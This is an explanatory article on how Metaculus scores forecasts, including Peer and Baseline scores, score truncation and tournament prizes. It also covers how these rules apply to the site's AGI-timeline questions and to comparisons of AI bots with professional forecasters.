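The general formula in the FAQ omits the division by 2 for continuous questions, but the published extremes imply it. The largest possible gap in log scores is ln(35/0.01), or 8.16, when one forecaster is at the cap and the others are at the floor. Without the division, the best Peer score would be +816, but Metaculus lists +408. For yes-or-no questions, where forecasts must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, the listed maximum of +691 matches the undivided formula.

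Suppose three people assigned densities of 8, 4 and 1 to the outcome. The first person's log score is 0.69 above the second's and 2.08 above the third's. These gaps average 1.39, which gives the first person a Peer score of +69. The table also shows what happens if the range is four times as wide and the forecasts stay the same.

| Original density | Baseline | Peer | Baseline, wider range | Peer, wider range |
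|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +104 | +69 | +173 | +69 |
| 4 | +69 | +17 | +139 | +17 |
| 1 | 0 | −87 | +69 | −87 |

Widening the range acts like a change of unit, so it doesn't change the Peer scores unless a forecast hits the floor or cap. Peer scores always sum to zero, because one forecaster's lead over another is the other's deficit. The Peer score is proper for the same beliefs as the Baseline score, because the average a forecaster is compared with excludes their own forecast.

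The Peer score gives people less reason to take part than the Baseline score does. Skipping a question still earns 0, but a score of 0 now means matching the average of the other forecasters' log scores. Someone who expects to fall below that average would do better to skip the question, even if they expect to score far above a flat forecast.

### Why the Community Prediction tends to beat its own members

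The Community Prediction, Metaculus's aggregate of its users' forecasts, usually has a positive Peer score. Metaculus says this is because the aggregate is less noisy and less biased than most individual forecasts and updates more often. There is also a purely mathematical reason.

The average of several log scores is the log of the geometric mean of the densities. An ordinary average is never below the geometric mean, so an equally weighted average of the forecasts never scores below the forecasters' average score. In the example above, the average density is 4.33 and the geometric mean is 3.17, so the equally weighted aggregate has a Peer score of +16 against the three forecasters. Metaculus explains that the Community Prediction for numeric questions is an average that gives recent forecasts more weight. It can therefore score below the forecasters' average if the newest forecasts are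 the worst. On yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction is a median, which is usually but not always above the geometric mean.

A positive Peer score for the aggregate is therefore weak evidence that the crowd knows much. If three people assigned densities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 to the outcome, the equally weighted average of their forecasts would have a Peer score of +8 but a Baseline score of −188.

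### Averaging over time

People can update their forecasts while a question is open, so Metaculus calculates a score for every moment and averages the results. A forecast stands until its author changes it. The time before someone's first forecast counts as 0, so a forecast that would earn +100 if made at the start earns +50 if made halfway through the question's scheduled life. Metaculus averages over time to reward people for keeping their forecasts up to date.

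When a question resolves before its scheduled close, Metaculus assigns a score of 0 to the remaining time, a rule it calls score truncation. Even an early, correct forecast can therefore earn a small score, especially on a question scheduled to stay open for decades.

To show why truncation is necessary, Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who wants to forecast whether they will be fired this year. Alex has a 20% chance of failing a review this week and being fired immediately. If they pass, they have a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and, if they pass, 5% for the other 51 weeks.

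Without truncation, the first week would make up the whole score if Alex were fired on the spot and only 1/52 of it otherwise. That gives Alex a reason to exaggerate the chance of early firing, and the best first-week forecast would be 93%. Metaculus compares the honest strategy with one that says 99% in the first week:

| Strategy | Expected Baseline without truncation | Expected Baseline with truncation |
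|---|---|---|
| Honest: 24%, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
| Exaggerated: 99%, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

With truncation, the first week counts for 1/52 of the score whatever happens, so the honest forecast is best again. For this to hold in general, the weight on each moment must not depend on the outcome.

Because scores are averaged over time, a person with good judgement who forgets to update can get a poor score. A spot score avoids this by counting only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, usually when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Many tournament questions hide the Community Prediction at first so that people can't copy it.

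### How tournaments turn scores into prizes

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. Entrants with a negative total win nothing, and the rest share the prize pool in proportion to the squares of their totals. If only two people finish above zero, with +300 and +100, they get 90% and 10% of the money.

Squaring the total encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also rewards risk. The expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance, so a forecaster might gain by making their scores more erratic. As the number of independent questions increases, the squared expected value grows with the square of that number, while the variance grows only in proportion to it. If a forecaster averages +10 per question with a standard deviation of 50, the squared expected value over 10 questions is 10,000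 and the variance is 25,000. Over 400 questions, they are 16 million and 1 million, so accuracy matters far more than luck. This calculation ignores the rule that negative totals win nothing, but it shows why the method comes close to being proper only when a tournament has many independent questions. Metaculus usually reduces the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the tournament.

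The previous prize formula was riskier because it used the exponential of a sum of log scores. Each was a Relative score, the base-2 log of the ratio of the forecaster's probability or density to the median of the others'. Metaculus multiplied the exponential by the share of the time the entrant had a forecast standing. Taking the exponential turned the sum into a product, so each question in effect multiplied an entrant's claim on the prize by that ratio raised to the power 1.44. Entrants who wanted to maximize their expected claim had a reason to concentrate their forecasts, much as they would if the score were the raw density.

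Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that Metaculus tournaments encouraged entrants to distort their probabilities to reach the few paid places and discouraged them from sharing information. Basing prizes on the size of an entrant's total score reduces the incentive to distort probabilities, but it doesn't encourage sharing, because information that improves a rival's forecast lowers one's own Peer score.

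### The dispute over points and the 2023 redesign

Until November 2023, Metaculus mainly scored forecasters with points that combined comparisons with a fixed reference and with other forecasters. The points were proper, but in 2021 the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that the points gave people the wrong reasons to take part. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains, forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. A person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more than someone who spent an hour researching one.

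Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (2021). In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Aguirre argued that the rule should give people a small reward for predicting because more predictions make the site more useful. Accurate forecasters would still earn many more points. People who only wanted points would do best by copying the existing consensus, which would leave the aggregate unchanged but make the crowd look more confident than it is.

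The reply reasonably defends the aggregate but does little to defend points as a measure of skill. Astral Codex Ten was partly reassured but still found it discouraging that careful guesses could earn fewer points than mass copying.

The redesign split the two purposes between two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, so it rewards people who forecast many questions well, while the Peer leaderboard uses an average. In early tests of the Peer leaderboard, the leaders were people who had been lucky on fewer than five questions. Requiring 30 questions put people with barely more than 30 at the top. The final version instead adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 until a person has 40, so someone who averages +40 on ten real questions gets +10.

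The Peer score also replaced the Relative score. Most people had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction is hard to beat, and many found this demoralising. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

Gains are no longer guaranteed under the new scores, since a forecaster can lose over 200 points on a confident miss, but copying the Community Prediction is still rewarded. A Metaculus staff member acknowledged that someone who always copied it would get a high Baseline total. Copying usually earns a positive Peer score too, for the reasons given above. Hiding the Community Prediction at the start of a question reduces the problem.

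### Comparing AI bots with professional forecasters

Metaculus now uses these scores in FutureEval, its programme for measuring how well AI systems forecast. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. On numeric questions, Metaculus requires bots to submit a full probability distribution so it can score the density at the outcome, as it does for people.

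The main comparison was between a team of the ten professionals and a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered. The analysts combined each team's forecasts by averaging the distributions for numeric questions and taking the median for yes-or-no questions. They then calculated a head-to-head score, which is essentially the difference between the two teams' log scores.

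The bot team averaged −1.25 per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. The bots had averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals scored higher on 64% of the spring 2026 questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so counting wins alone would have made the teams look further apart than they were.

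The bots did better than the professionals on the 21 numeric questions, averaging +3.47, and worse on the 63 yes-or-no questions, averaging −2.51. If the head-to-head score is divided by 2, as the Peer score is, +3.47 means that the bot team typically put about 7% more density on the outcome than the professionals did. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few questions.

These figures are for the pooled teams, and pooling helps most when members disagree. When Metaculus ranked the professionals and bots individually on the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

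## The log score on questions about when advanced AI will arrive

Metaculus's two best-known questions about advanced AI both ask for a date. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479) opened in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (question 5121) opened that August. Forecasters often call them the weak and strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) questions.

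Each question requires a single system that can pass four tests. For the weak question, the system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score 90% on Winograd schemas (questions about what a pronoun refers to), reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. For the strong question, the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who deliberately try to expose the system as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

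Metaculus listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026, and the strong question's page still showed no resolution on 6 December. The table gives the median of the Community Prediction, the date by which the crowd gave arrival a 50% chance. The first row comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the second from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the rest from Metaculus itself.

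| When the estimate stood | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The crowd remains very uncertain. In October 2026, the middle half of its probability on the strong question ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

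### What a flat forecast predicts

The flat forecast behind the Baseline score depends on how Metaculus drew the axis. The weak question's range runs from March 2020 to 2200, and both ends are open. In the copy of its chart that Longterm Wiki stored, the axis has 18 labels. The first four all read 2020, the eleventh reads 2030, and the last three read 2096, 2141 and 2200. If the labels are evenly spaced, the axis is logarithmic, and this formula fits them to within about four years:

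$$t=180\times\frac{1000^{u}-1}{999}.$$

Here $u$ is the position along the axis, from 0 to 1, and $t$ is the number of years after March 2020.

A forecast that is flat on this axis puts 5% of its probability beyond each end and spreads the other 90% evenly over $u$. More than a fifth of the total probability falls in 2020, and about 52% falls between March 2020 and the end of 2029. The median is around September 2025, so "chance" on this question means a forecast that weak AGI will arrive soon after the question opens.

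The flat forecast is now easy to beat because, by December 2026, more than half its probability was on dates that had already passed. A forecaster with no opinion about AI could remove that probability and scale up the rest. This would give 2.1 times the flat density on every remaining date, for a score of +37 at that moment.

The logarithmic axis also lowers scores if AI arrives early and raises them if it arrives late. If weak AGI arrives in September 2027, a forecast with a given probability density per year scores 61 points less than it would on a linear axis over the same range. If it arrives in 2100, the same density scores 56 points more. The two axes give equal scores at around 2046. However, the logarithmic axis lets forecasters be more precise about the near future. Each of its steps covers about three months in 2027, whereas 200 equal steps over the 180-year range would each cover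 about 11 months.

### A shorter range for the strong question

In both February and October 2025, Metaculus listed the strong question's closing date as 24 December 2199. By early 2026 the closing date was January 2080, and the chart's labels ran from 2020 to 2079.

Suppose the axis was linear before and after the change, with the upper end moving from 2200 to 2080 and staying open. One forecaster submits a normal distribution centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Another submits a curve of the same width centred on 2033. If strong AGI arrives at the start of 2030, their scores at any moment before then are:

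| Question range | Baseline, centred on 2030 | Baseline, centred on 2033 | Peer score of the first against the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2200 | +161 | +136 | +25 |
| 2020–2080 | +106 | +81 | +25 |

Shortening the range to a third of its length triples the flat density, which lowers both Baseline scores by 55 points. The Peer score doesn't change, because the gap between the forecasters stays the same. If the old axis was logarithmic, like the weak question's, the change lowered the Baseline scores by only about 8 points, because the flat forecast already had a high density around 2030 on that axis.

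Peer scores change if strong AGI arrives after 2080, the end of the question's range. A forecaster who expected 2090 and one who expected 2190 then get the same score if they put the same total probability after 2080.

### Why an early arrival earns so little

The strong question opened in August 2020. If it resolves in April 2030, score truncation will set the score for the remaining 50 years of its schedule to zero. A forecast that has stood since the opening will then count for 9.6 of 59 years, or 16%, which reduces the first forecaster's score from +106 to +17.

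With the old closing date, only 5% of the schedule would have counted, reducing the +161 to +9. The shorter schedule lowers this forecaster's Baseline score at each moment but nearly doubles the final score. It triples the final Peer score, from about +1 to +4, because the Peer score at each moment is the same and more of the schedule counts.

Truncation reduces the reward, but the rule stays proper. Every day has the same weight no matter when the event happens, and multiplying a proper score by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report has the highest expected score. The weight must be fixed in advance, as Metaculus notes, but moving the closing date changes it. A forecaster in 2020 who guessed that the site would shorten the schedule only if AGI came to look close would have had a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early date, because early dates would then carry more weight.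 Few people are likely to have planned that far ahead.

In practice, dilution gives forecasters little reason to take care. Reporting a bell curve half as wide as it should be lowers the expected Baseline score at any moment by about 40 points, but on a 59-year schedule, a whole year of that mistake lowers the expected final score by only 0.7 points. Final scores also depend heavily on the date of arrival. If the first forecaster had been equally precise and equally right about April 2060, the final score would have been +71 instead of +17.

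Forecasters also have little incentive to update. A bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years has 15% of its probability on past dates by December 2026, and half by the start of 2030. Removing the past dates at that point would double the density on the remaining dates and raise the score at that moment by 35 points. But removing past dates continuously from August 2020 until resolution in April 2030 would raise the final score by only 1.4 points.

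Forecasters may put probability on past dates deliberately. Both questions ask when a qualifying system was first announced, so either could resolve to the announcement date of a system that already exists. On 26 October 2026, the Community Prediction put a quarter of its probability on weak AGI before 23 September 2026. Some of that probably came from forecasts that people had forgotten, and some from people who thought an existing system would turn out to qualify. If no existing system qualified, putting a quarter of the probability there lowered the Community Prediction's Baseline score at that moment by at least 14 points.

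### How forecasts about AI have done so far

In 2023, Metaculus studied 88 resolved AI questions that asked for a number or a date. The analysts rescaled each range to length 1 and calculated CRPS, where lower is better. The Community Prediction averaged 0.096 and a flat forecast averaged 0.172. A second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then made the result more extreme to correct for excess caution. It averaged 0.103.

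The log score ranked the two aggregates in the same order but separated them more clearly. The Community Prediction averaged 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842 (higher is better). If these are natural logarithms, the Community Prediction typically put about 14% more density on the outcome. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and that making its forecasts more extreme made this worse. Once a forecast is already bad, further overconfidence barely changes its CRPS but keeps lowering its log score.

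The study is good evidence that the crowd's forecasts were more informative than a flat forecast, but weaker evidence that its forecasts of AGI dates are accurate. The questions included ones about company strategy, legislation and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warned that a good record across them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

More recent results mostly show people underestimating AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, mainly in geopolitics and economics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion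 Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than the participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

The pattern continued. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI scored 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution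 to one of the seven in September 2026.

These misses share a cause, since faster general progress moves many benchmarks at once, so ten of them are much weaker evidence about a forecaster than ten independent misses. Peer scores can also fail to show a shared mistake, because if everyone expects AGI ten years too late, the scores still sum to zero and someone still ranks first. The Baseline score does show the error, if the flat forecast is a sensible comparison.

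### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Anyone who answered the strong question when it opened has waited more than six years for a score. Astral Codex Ten raised the general objection that someone who wins a bet in 100 years won't be alive to enjoy the money. The delay also means that forecasters can't learn from their mistakes and readers can't tell whom to trust. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions on which it could evaluate the crowd's forecast from five years before resolution.

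For shorter delays, from a day to ten years, the blogger niplav compared about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus with about 45,000 from PredictionBook, another forecasting site. Forecasts made long before resolution were generally less accurate, but the results differed between the two sites.

Prediction markets can pay people before a question resolves. A trader who buys shares in an outcome can sell them at a profit once others come to agree, as Astral Codex Ten points out, although this works only if information arrives gradually. The log score on Metaculus offers no equivalent. Someone who predicted in 2020 that advanced AI would arrive in 2030 has not yet received a score for it, even though the crowd's forecast has since moved towards theirs.

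Astral Codex Ten also suggested finding out who does best on short-term questions and asking those people about long-term ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but the XPT results are a reason for caution about which short-term questions to use. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on other topics, and they were the group that predicted slower AI progress. A record on AI questions would be more relevant, although even that would not show whether someone can forecast well 20 years ahead.

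Reciprocal scoring removes the wait. The organisers divide forecasters into groups and score each person on how well they predict another group's forecast, which is available as soon as everyone has finished. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if people expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for everyone to converge on.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper score based on the real outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This shows that the method can motivate people as well as real outcomes do, but not that it works when nobody in either group knows much about the subject.

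Applied to the log score, reciprocal scoring replaces $\ln q(y)$ with $\ln q(m)$, where $m$ is the other group's median. The rule is still strictly proper, but for beliefs about $m$. Someone who has good reasons to expect AGI in 2030 but knows that the other group will say 2060 does best by reporting 2060. In this form, the method also can't measure people's uncertainty about the date, because a person can be very unsure when AGI will arrive and almost certain what the others will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* to use it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which is easier to defend than using it alone.

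The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. In one, forecasters predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The median superforecaster said 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median expert said 2046. Hadshar judges these criteria harder than those of Metaculus's weak question and easier than those of its strong one. The Metaculus crowd was then predicting 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one.

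During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while that of the nine AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have persuaded one another or learned what the others were going to say, and reciprocal scoring rewards both. If the strong question resolves in 2030, as Metaculus forecasters now expect, the easier XPT criteria will presumably have been met by then, five years before the superforecasters' interval begins.

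### When the criteria are the problem

A forecaster can get a poor score on these questions while being right about what AI can do. Suppose two people agree that current systems could pass all four of the weak question's tests, but one expects somebody to run the tests properly in 2027 and the other in 2032. Their scores will differ a great deal, only because they disagree about when the tests will be run.

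In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the crowd expected weak AGI in January 2026. That month passed without a resolution, and by June 2026 the estimate had slipped to 2028. Over the same period, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected, and the estimate for the strong question moved much closer. The delay in the weak question is better explained by a few awkward details in its criteria than by general pessimism about AI, which can't easily explain both movements. An AI company has little commercial reason to make its best model learn an old Atari game within a fixed number of hours.

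Benchmark forecasts are easier to judge than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If someone predicts 32% on FrontierMath and the result is 94%, the forecast was wrong, whatever one thinks the benchmark measures. Separate questions on each of the four AGI criteria would make the date forecasts somewhat easier to judge, because they would show whether a forecaster had misjudged the Turing test, the Atari game or the difficulty of combining everything in one system.

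Changing the definition can also change the answer far more than a scoring rule could detect. After the XPT, the organisers asked superforecasters about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median probability of that by 2070 was 13%, although the tournament's median date for "advanced AI" had been 2060. Wording mattered even when the questions were supposedly about the same thing. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072.
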